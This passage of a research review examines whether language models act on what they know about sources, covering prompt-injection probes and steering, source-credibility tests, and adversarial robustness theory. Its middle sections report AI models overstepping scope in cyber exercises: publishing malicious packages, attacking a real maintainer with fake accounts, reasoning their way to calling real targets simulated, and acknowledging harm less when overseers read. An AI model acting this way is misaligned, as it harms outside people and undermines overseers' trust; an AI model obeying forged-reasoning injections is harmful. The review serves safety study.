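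A probe trained only to detect injections showed the opposite pattern. On the Qwen model, its AUC was 0.90 for failed attacks and 0.64 for successful ones. Detecting an attack also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, which examined 634 steps where a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but failed to defend against it.

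### The dispute over causation

These results are all correlations, and they fit two explanations. The framing may change the role that the model represents, and that change may make the model comply. Or the framing may affect the represented role and the model's willingness to comply separately, in which case correcting the representation would not stop the attack.

Mogford, a professional AI security tester, reproduced the main effects on gpt-oss-20b and then tried to separate these explanations. Steering the activations along the probe's reasoning direction barely changed the success of forged reasoning. Steering along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks also had little effect. The first result was therefore uninformative, because the method failed even with a direction chosen to change the outcome.

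Patching the activations on a forged passage with those from its reworded version lowered the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size lowered it just as much, so the effect could not be attributed to role. Mogford also suspects that the role score only correlates with the real cause of success, because about 95% of the difference between forged and reworded passages lay outside the directions the role probes use, and the score no longer predicted success among passages written in the same style. The tests used only 16 harmful questions, and Mogford draws no conclusion from them.

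Charles Ye, commenting as charlescye, agreed that the probe measures a consequence of the model's role representation, and that the probe's direction isn't the one that controls behaviour. Ye's team had also tried steering, but the promising early results weren't robust. Ye bases the causal argument on the experiment with a fixed command. Because the user score comes before the response, compliance can't have caused it. Any hidden common cause would have to vary with the real tags when the text is constant, respond to false claims about the source, and affect compliance. Ye argues that anything with all three properties is role identity or a part of it.

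This has the form of an instrumental-variables argument, a method from economics in which the researcher changes something that influences a cause and looks for a change in the outcome. The argument requires the framing to affect compliance only through the represented role, and a regression in the original paper casts some doubt on that. The regression predicts success from the user score and the role that the framing claims. At the same user score, the odds of success are about 4.4 times as high when the framing claims to be from a user as when it claims to be from a tool. Either the score measures the represented role imperfectly, or the framing also affects compliance in some other way.

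Another possible route is the distinction between instructions and data, which Yu and colleagues studied. It plausibly varies with the tags, and a claim that the user is speaking would shift it too. A broad definition of role identity might include this distinction. But the two have different practical consequences, because a model could correctly represent that a passage came from a web page and still treat it as an instruction.

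#### Steering with claimed sources

Steering worked in a follow-up experiment from July 2026, after the earlier attempt had failed. The experiment used gpt-oss-20b and a fixed command on a web page, introduced by text that attributed it either to a user or to a tool. The steering vector was the model's average activations on the command when it was attributed to a user, minus the average when it was attributed to a tool. Adding this vector to commands attributed to a tool raised the attack success rate from almost zero to nearly 80%. Subtracting it from commands attributed to a user lowered the rate to almost zero. The experiment made 50 attempts at each steering strength. In 20 further attempts, a random vector of the same size did not produce the same increase.

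This is much better causal evidence than the correlations, because the text stays the same while the activations change. But the vector contains every difference between the command's activations under the two attributions, including any change in how much the command resembles an instruction. The comparison with a random vector can't rule out that a specific feature other than role causes the effect.

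The real tag marked the page as tool output throughout, so the vector represents the text's claimed source. The experiment shows that the model acts on a representation an attacker can influence, but it doesn't test whether the model acts on the tag. A vector computed from neutral passages under real user and tool tags would test that, and comparing the strengths at which the two vectors change behaviour would indicate how much weight the model gives each cue.

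### Which level of learning each study reaches

If swapping a tag in the input changes a model's behaviour, that shows the tag has a causal effect on the behaviour, but not where the model represents the tag.

| Evidence | Distinction tested | Level established |
|---|---|---|
| Role probes | Enclosing tag | Decodable on neutral text; the same probes follow style under conflict |
| Source-role probes | Instruction or data | Decodable, even when quotation marks point the wrong way |
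| Edits along the source-role direction | Instruction or data | Some causal use on simple prompts, none detected on AgentDojo |
| Policy under different tags | Enclosing tag | Causal use, but in the wrong direction |
| False statement under different roles | Role and its label | Causal use in deciding whether to name an error |
| Steering with claimed sources | Source claimed in the text | Causal use of a proxy cue |

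None of them shows that a model uses the tag when other cues conflict with it, and the successful injections are direct evidence that gpt-oss-20b does not. The tag was correct in every attempt, but the agent still obeyed the command in up to 70% of cases when the surrounding text raised the command's user score.

Newer closed models mostly resist forged reasoning, but Ye and colleagues suspect that these models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. If so, the models still rely on style. An attacker with a closer imitation could fool them, and they might also discount their own reasoning when its phrasing is unusual.

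## Behavioural tests of whether models act on source quality

Role tags mark where each passage in a prompt came from, but nothing marks whether its contents are reliable. To test whether models act on reliability, researchers give a model several sources that disagree, change the quality of one, and measure how much the answer changes. Some also ask the model to judge that source in isolation. If the model finds a fault in the source but still relies on it when answering, it has failed to apply a judgement it can make. Missing the fault in both settings may instead mean that the model doesn't know enough to find it.

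### Impossible statistics in a group conversation

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, ran more than a million such trials on six models: Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. Each trial shows the model a workplace message thread in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an internal analyst and a third party estimate the same quantity. The quantity is customer retention in the venture-capital threads, return on advertising in the marketing threads and disease prevalence in the public-health threads. The model then gives a single estimate.

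The experiment varies how the analyst's message presents its figure. The message may give a bare number, describe a sound method with valid statistics, impossible statistics or none, or use technical jargon that doesn't suit the question. In one venture-capital example of impossible statistics, the analyst reports 75% retention from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 points wide, and an interval of 0.06 points would require a sample of roughly eight million.

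The Source Preference Index measures how far the model follows the analyst:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources that take a position. In one trial, the other sources put retention at about 82%, while the analyst put it at 49% with an impossibly narrow interval. Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52% to 55%. The midpoint of that range gives an index of (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.86, so the model's estimate was most of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure.

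When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a bare number or unsuitable jargon had almost no influence. A sound method had a lot of influence, and adding valid statistics increased it further. Adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74% of that increase.

Pradhan and Goley also gave each model the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review. The models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. For Opus 4.5, the table compares these reviews with the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence in the thread.

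| Subject | Impossible statistic | Reviews naming the flaw | Share with method only | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Interval far too narrow | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Public health | Correlation higher than the measurements allow | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Marketing | p-value below the possible minimum | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |

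The pooled figure of 74% hides how different these rows are. In venture capital, Opus gave the analyst no extra influence for the impossible interval. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 behaved the same way to within a point, while the other three models gave it at least some credit. The first three models therefore seem to have discarded the bad numbers, although they kept their trust in an analyst who had reported them. (The shares average over threads with different amounts of agreement, so they are less tightly controlled than the index.)

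In the marketing case, models failed mostly because they didn't recognize the flaw, rather than because they recognized it and didn't act on it. The analyst describes an experiment on 14 regions, seven of which received the advertising, and reports a p-value of 0.00003. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions from 14, so the smallest p-value the test can produce is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. No model named this flaw in more than 23% of reviews.

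The public health results are the best evidence that models fail to act on flaws they detect. Five of the six models named the flaw in at least 75% of reviews, yet all six gave the analyst a larger share when the correlation was impossible than when it was valid. But the reviews tested detection only on flawed claims, so a model that objected to every high correlation would score well even if it couldn't tell impossible correlations from valid ones.

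The models' written reasoning shows the failure more directly. In the venture-capital threads, the reasoning of the five models for which it was available included doubts about the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of cases, but the models still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three quarters of those cases. In the trial above, Sonnet's reasoning described the interval as suspicious but then gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

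### Whether prompts produce selective doubt

If a model can find a flaw but doesn't look for it, telling it to look should help. Pradhan and Goley tested three such instructions. A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically made little difference. An instruction to check each source's statistics reduced the influence of impossible statistics in all six models, but also that of valid ones. The third was a checklist naming the exact flaws, which nobody could write without knowing them in advance.

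They conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because no model clearly lowered its trust in the impossible statistics while keeping its trust in the valid ones. Their figures for the checklist also allow a more favourable reading. Each cell gives the index without the checklist, then with it.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
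| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.28 |

The difference grew in every model, although the smaller changes may be noise. So the checklist made the models more selective as well as shifting their overall trust. Only Opus became much more selective when given the more realistic instruction to check the statistics. A user without the answer key would mostly get a model that doubts good and bad evidence alike.

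### What a probe at the final token can miss

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on Qwen and OLMo to see which signs of quality the models represent. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another. Probes for methodology, which separated a suitable method from unsuitable jargon, had an AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo on the new subject. Probes for numerical validity scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to guessing. When the prompt contained only the analyst's claim, the validity probes averaged 0.87 and 0.88.

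They interpret the drop as suppression of a validity signal that the model has in isolation. But the isolated score may not measure validity. It counts a probe as successful even if it ranks the statements backwards, which happened in most transfers to or from public health. The venture-capital and marketing probes did agree on a direction, but the impossible venture-capital version adds a p-value and the impossible marketing version makes a p-value smaller, so both probes may have detected unusually small p-values. In Qwen, the marketing probe separated the venture-capital claims perfectly, although Qwen named the marketing flaw in only 1% of its reviews.

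Reading only the last token could miss a signal held elsewhere, as with Haller and colleagues' probes, because the model can attend directly to the analyst's numbers while it writes its answer. The valid and invalid public-health messages differ by only two characters in a long thread. In the venture-capital case, 16% of Qwen's reasoning and 12% of OLMo's included doubts about the impossible interval, so the models could at least sometimes get the information they needed from earlier tokens.

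A nonlinear probe did no better, nor did a probe placed after the model's reasoning, but both also read only a single position. Testing only across subjects could also miss a distinction the model does represent, because it might represent an impossible correlation and an impossible interval in unrelated ways. A more sensitive experiment would train a probe within each subject at the tokens just after the statistic. Swapping the activations at those tokens between valid and impossible versions would then show whether they affect the estimate.

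There is better evidence that Qwen uses methodology as a cue. Pradhan and Goley scrambled the tokens of the analyst's message with noise, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. When the analyst appeared alone, restoring the early layers recovered much of the original estimate, so the wording causally affects the answer. The recovery looked almost the same for valid and impossible statistics. The model had to answer without reasoning first, so these results may not hold when it reasons at length.

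They suggest that training on published text rewards attention to analytical style but gives models little reason to check the numbers, since published statistics are nearly always consistent with one another. Training would then not force a model to learn whether numbers are valid, because it could use methodology as a proxy. They haven't tested this explanation by changing the training data.

### Source labels and the benefit of reasoning

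Most people can tell an encyclopedia from fan fiction without the statistics needed to check an interval. The SMeL Test, in which Ahdritz and Kleiman found the gap between stated and applied judgement mentioned at the start, sorts sources of this kind into three categories: trustworthy ones with editorial review, such as encyclopedias and established newspapers; potentially trustworthy ones, such as forums and blogs; and untrustworthy ones that are fictional or have no named author. Another model wrote most of the documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, so the tested models couldn't already know the facts.

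In the first task, the model gets one untrustworthy source that answers a factual question, and should decline to answer. In the second, a good source and a bad one contradict each other. In the third, the model writes a factual summary from a good and a bad source, and should leave out claims that appear only in the bad one. Every document has a web address, and every prompt warns the model to discard untrustworthy sources.

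The first task was the hardest, with every model making errors more than 35% of the time and most repeating the untrustworthy claim in nearly every case. The models did much better when a good source contradicted the bad one, so they could use source quality to choose between answers but rarely used it to reject the only answer available. Larger Gemma and Llama models were not reliably better than smaller ones in the same family, which makes lack of capacity a less likely explanation.

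Reasoning models did better on all three tasks, and on some of them the gap between stated and applied judgement disappeared. Ahdritz and Kleiman attribute this to the models writing down a verdict on each source before answering. The answer then depends on text that includes the verdict, which the model would otherwise produce only if asked. But reasoning models are also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written verdict. They sometimes warned against a source in their reasoning and copied its claim anyway, much as Sonnet did with the suspicious interval. The test dates from 2025 and its best models were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its error rates are out of date.

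The test also doesn't show which cue the models used, because style and web address always agree in the invented documents. Scores were generally lower on 413 pairs of real news articles, where reliable and unreliable sources wrote in similar styles. We would expect this if the models relied partly on style, but the real articles also differed from the invented documents in other ways.

### Repetition against reputation

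Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed style altogether. They gave 13 open models two tables that differed in one fact about an invented person, place or organisation, and asked which value was right. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. Most models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social-media accounts.

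Repetition reversed this preference. When the same social-media account's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. The repetition added no evidence, but it shifted the preference by 30 percentage points on average. When two different accounts supported a single copy of the table, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still favoured the government's table.

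The researchers also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source comparison, the stated preference was in the same direction as the applied one but stronger, and in 38 it was significantly reversed. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but in most cases didn't restore the original order. But when Schuster and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables and also gave it a prompt about credibility, the effect fell by nearly 80%. The network was no larger than before, so a shortage of parameters can't have been the main obstacle.

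The models had to answer without first writing any reasoning. The two claims were equally plausible and neither was true, so the experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy.

### Evidence that cannot settle the question

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) studies a different error, in which a model treats impressive evidence as a reason to answer a question that no evidence can settle. Aggarwal asks a model, acting as an analyst assistant, whether an asset's price will be higher on a later date. The model can give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome is unpredictable. Aggarwal counts any probability as a commitment.

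Twelve models committed to an answer in 24.5% of cases when they saw a small panel of market data, 37.6% when they saw a fuller panel with real technical indicators, and 36.8% when every number in the full panel was false. The false numbers were designed to be undetectable. They came from the same asset on another date and agreed with one another, so the models didn't miss a visible fault, as they had with the impossible statistics. The amount of data shown therefore affected the models' willingness to answer, whether or not the data were true.

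The averages combine very different models. Three Claude models committed 1.4% of the time with the small panel and 40.3% with either full panel. In the main comparison, four other models never committed, although most of the replies from one of them were unreadable. Another three nearly always committed.

In a related experiment, models shown a full panel committed to an answer in 54% of cases. Instructing them to decide first whether the question was knowable reduced this to 10%, whereas an equally long instruction to be thorough left it at 48%. Once a model had labelled a question unpredictable, it committed less than 1% of the time. The models could tell knowable questions from unknowable ones and usually acted on the distinction after stating it, as we would expect if they represent it but don't use it unless prompted.

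However, the size of the failure depends on what counts as commitment. An answer of 52% to a question about a coin flip shows little overconfidence. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count, the rate with a full panel is 7.5% instead of 54%.

### Real and simulated surroundings

A model that acts on a computer network may also have to judge whether the people and systems it reaches are real. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems. The models were doing exercises that involved attacking a fictional target. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

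In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this, but concluded after further tests that the reasoning was biased.

In one of these tests, separate copies of the model examined, without the preceding context, each output the model had received during the incident, and judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in its reasoning after only about 1% of its actions.

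Part of this gap comes from how the models were compared. The copies answered a direct question, while the original model raised the issue only when it chose to, and didn't mention it after 27% of actions. The copies also weren't given the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access. That assurance is a good reason to doubt realistic output at first, but enough evidence should overcome the doubt. If we start with a 1% chance that the internet is real, three independent observations that are each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation raise the chance to 91%. The model's observations were not independent, since one very good simulation could explain them all, but such a simulation would be unusual.

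Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. In some replays, just before the model committed to publishing the package, Anthropic gave it stronger evidence that the target was real but left it to draw that conclusion itself. The share of replays in which it remarked that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When a line of output instead stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned that route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

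The position of a warning also mattered. A reminder to touch only systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the context, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and went ahead with the attack. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue. Knowing that a target is real therefore isn't enough if the model gets the scope of the task wrong.

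### Statements about harm and attacks that continued

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, investigated a separate July 2026 incident in which it had deliberately given models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

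In their full analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that carries a model's earlier work forward when its context fills up. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation. Once they had added about four statements, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but when allowed to continue, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16. Adding a further section with instructions not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

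This may not be a clear separation of knowledge from action, because the question itself may have prompted the judgement. A model can answer correctly when asked about harm without having considered it during the task. Across the models tested, reasoning about real-world harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked. In the other runs, we can't tell whether the model disregarded the danger or never assessed it.

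The two investigations seem to have reached different conclusions about whether telling Mythos 5 that its target is real will stop it. Anthropic's notice was a single explicit line in the latest output, whereas the AISI researchers placed their facts in a long summary of earlier work. This may explain the different results, since delay affected how well Anthropic's scope reminder worked, but the tasks also differed.

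The AISI team ran another 100 simulated scenarios on eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer, including two that never did. Later Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5 but suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so they may not show the same restraint in situations that don't look like one. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the outputs it received were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weak evidence of how it would treat people it believed were real.

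### Habit and task pressure as rival explanations

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to complete a task influences the conclusion. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

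Anthropic's incident shows a similar bias. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged real-world effects in up to 88% of answers when investigators paused the transcript and asked about them. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. It acknowledged possible harm more often (27% against 13%) when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

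A learned habit could produce some of the same errors, since training almost entirely on simulated networks puts little pressure on a model to learn the exceptions. The invalid arguments favoured simulation, but that doesn't rule out habit, because the maintainer was real and any mistake about that had to go in that direction. Habit explains less well why the answers depended on who would read them. Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no definite one. Biased reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning but didn't become more frequent as training went on.

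The impossible statistics show that a model can fail to apply what it knows even when the task puts little pressure on it, since an estimate close to the other three sources would have completed the task just as well. The market forecasts are harder to interpret because the prompt casts the model as an analyst with a client, so declining may look like a failure to help.

An experiment could test whether a model calls its surroundings simulated out of habit or under pressure to finish its task, by changing which belief lets it finish. Suppose the model must deliver a message to a real person, and the task ends if it decides that the recipient is simulated. A model acting out of habit would stop too often, while one under pressure to finish would find reasons to treat a simulated recipient as real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested only situations in which calling the target simulated allowed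 the attack to continue.

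## Adversarial robustness studies

In the behavioural tests, researchers wrote the conflicting evidence in advance and measured how often models mishandled it. An attacker instead searches for an input on which a particular model fails. Much of the research on such searches uses image classifiers. There, an adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. If L is the loss of a network with weights θ on a picture x with label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

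max L(θ, x + δ, y), with every pixel of δ between −ε and ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. A common method, projected gradient descent, changes the picture in steps that each raise the loss, bringing every pixel back within the limit after each one.

Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial change of the same size. Suppose a linear classifier adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and every pixel can change by 0.01 in either direction. Random changes mostly cancel, so they typically shift the score by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all add up, which shifts the score by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. A model can therefore make a distinction correctly in any number of tests with random variation and still fail to make it under attack.

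### Predictive features that an attacker can change

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced many adversarial examples to features that help a network classify ordinary pictures. The paper defines the usefulness of a feature f as the average of y·f(x) over pictures x with labels y, which are coded as +1 or −1. The feature's robust usefulness is the average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach by adding a change δ to each picture. Suppose a feature based on a faint texture is either +1 or −1 and matches the label on 95% of pictures. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If an attacker can flip it on every picture, its robust usefulness is −1.

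Ordinary training rewards a feature only for how well it predicts the label. In the simplest linear classifier, the loss depends on nothing else about the feature, so gradient descent does not favor an animal's ears over a texture that is equally predictive. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet training with any standard loss produces one that is accurate but fragile.

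"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) uses a relabelled training set to show that fragile features are predictive in real pictures. The researchers chose a target class for each picture, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it with the target. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

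| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If every dog is relabeled as a cat, the visible shape predicts the new label perfectly in training but always gives the wrong answer in the test. A network that relied only on shape would score 0%, so the networks must have learned a good deal from the tiny alterations, even though they could have fit the training labels using shape alone.

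In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept mainly the features a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, so fragility depends on the data as well as the training method. But choosing those features required first training a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite examples by Nakkiran that exploit no useful feature.

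### Whether robustness needs a larger network

Adversarial training makes fragile features costly by training the network on attacked pictures:

min over θ of the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how large a network must be to learn to resist such attacks. They began with a very small network for classifying handwritten digits and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, but when trained on adversarial examples generated by projected gradient descent, they gave the same answer for every picture.

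The collapse may occur because ignoring the picture is the best a small network can do under attack. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, whatever the input, has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, which no attacker can raise. Ignoring the picture is therefore the best option if every other classifier the small network can represent has a higher loss under attack. It could also be that a robust network of that size exists but gradient descent fails to find it. Either way, the loss under attack fell as the networks grew, with the same data and attacker, as the capacity explanation predicts.

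Making a network larger did not make up for the lack of the right training signal. After ordinary training, a much larger digit-recognition network scored 99.2%, but 6.4% under a single-step gradient attack. After adversarial training, the same design scored 95.6% against a single-step attack and 89.3% against the strongest attack tested. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) likewise found that widening a network helped against simple gradient-based attacks but not against a stronger optimisation-based one.

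Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.2% for a wide network trained normally. Under a strong attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was only 45.8%. Fragile features therefore differ from style in the role-tag example, which is almost redundant once the model knows the tag. Fragile features add predictive information, so giving them up raises the ordinary loss.

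### A lower bound on the number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that, under certain assumptions, small models can't fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that produces it. A low constant means that small changes to the input can't change the answer much. Their bound is approximately

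Lip(f) ≳ √(nd/p)

where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of values that describe each input, and p is the number of parameters. The symbol ≳ leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the model fits the noise.

The argument starts with a single function of Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data is drawn. On the distributions the theorem covers, a smooth function of many variables stays close to its average almost everywhere, so it rarely matches random ±1 labels. Its probability of fitting all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). The probability that at least one of N such functions fits is therefore at most about N·exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless log N is about as large as nd/L². For a network with p parameters, log N is roughly p, which gives the bound that p must be at least about nd/L².

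A dataset the size of the standard handwritten-digit set has n = 60,000 pictures of d = 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Ignoring the omitted factors, a network with 60,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least √784 = 28. The bound falls to about 4 with 3 million parameters and to 1 with 47 million. If the pictures lie about one unit apart, a constant of 28 allows the output to change from −1 to +1 over a distance of 2/28, or about 0.07. Fitting the labels smoothly takes d times as many parameters as the roughly n needed just to fit them.

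Real pictures vary in fewer ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke consider an effective dimension between 15 and 150 for the digits, which lowers the number of parameters required to between 1 and 10 million. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. By similar reasoning, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet classifier might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robustly trained ones in 2021 had about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons "highly speculative".

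The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, whose size is limited.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function of them stays close to its average with high probability, as it does for Gaussian data.
- The labels contain noise, and the model fits them more closely than a perfect predictor could without memorising that noise.

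The conclusion doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise, as Bubeck and Sellke point out. The numbers also depend heavily on the assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) examines distributions whose functions stay less close to their averages. For these distributions, the guaranteed bound falls to roughly n√d/p when a network is much larger than its dataset. In the digit example, this requires about 1.7 million parameters instead of 47 million. Peter proves that the stronger bound fails for some of these distributions once the network is large enough.

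Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stays fragile however many parameters it has.

The law can't be used to estimate how many parameters a language model needs to keep track of its sources, because prompts are discrete tokens with no natural distance between them, and a model that sees most of its training text only once or a few times may never fit that text below its noise level. More importantly, smoothness is the wrong goal, because a model should react sharply when a role tag changes and hardly at all when the style does. In the earlier example with the score s = a·tag + b·style, the Lipschitz constant is √(a² + b²). It is √10, about 3.2, both for the model with a = 3 and b = 1, which follows the tag when the two conflict, and for the model with a = 1 and b = 3, which follows the style.

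### Superposition as a cause of vulnerability

Superposition offers a more specific reason why limited capacity could make a network fragile. Suppose a network stores evidence for four classes in two dimensions, with classes 1 and 3 in opposite directions along one axis and classes 2 and 4 in opposite directions along the other. If x_i is the evidence for class i, the scores for the first two classes are

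z₁ = x₁ − x₃

z₂ = x₂ − x₄

An input with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.9 and no other evidence belongs to class 1. If an attacker adds 0.2 to x₃, z₁ falls to 0.8 and the network chooses class 2. Class 1 still has the most evidence, and the attacker didn't change the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks on a task of this kind. They predicted the best attack from the directions in which each network stored its classes, then compared it with attacks found by projected gradient descent. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the predicted direction in a linear network is the gradient of the difference between two class scores,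 and projected gradient descent follows a closely related gradient.

Their experiments that changed the amount of superposition are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the number of dimensions fixed, adding classes steadily reduced accuracy under attack. They also varied the correlations in the data. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and attacks on one network worked on another only 5% of the time. When correlations were strong across all the classes, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

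In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser, which increased superposition, generally made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Sparser data could affect vulnerability in other ways, but the link also appeared in the opposite experiment, where adversarial training at a given sparsity reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. If superposition causes the vulnerability, robust networks would have to represent fewer features or be wider, which fits the results of Mądry and colleagues.

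#### Tests on real image classifiers

Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network or count its features, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 classifiers with different degrees of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned set. Its reconstruction error was lower for more robust classifiers, which they interpret as less superposition. But a network whose activations vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if its features overlapped just as much. In the last block of layers, adversarial images activated an average of 351 autoencoder features, compared with 126 for normal images. We would expect this if attacks exploit interference, but an attack could also activate unusual features for other reasons.

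Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition more directly by narrowing the layer before the output of a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model. They used the output weights to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. When they kept the layer at full width and increased weight decay, which made the activations vary in fewer dimensions, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

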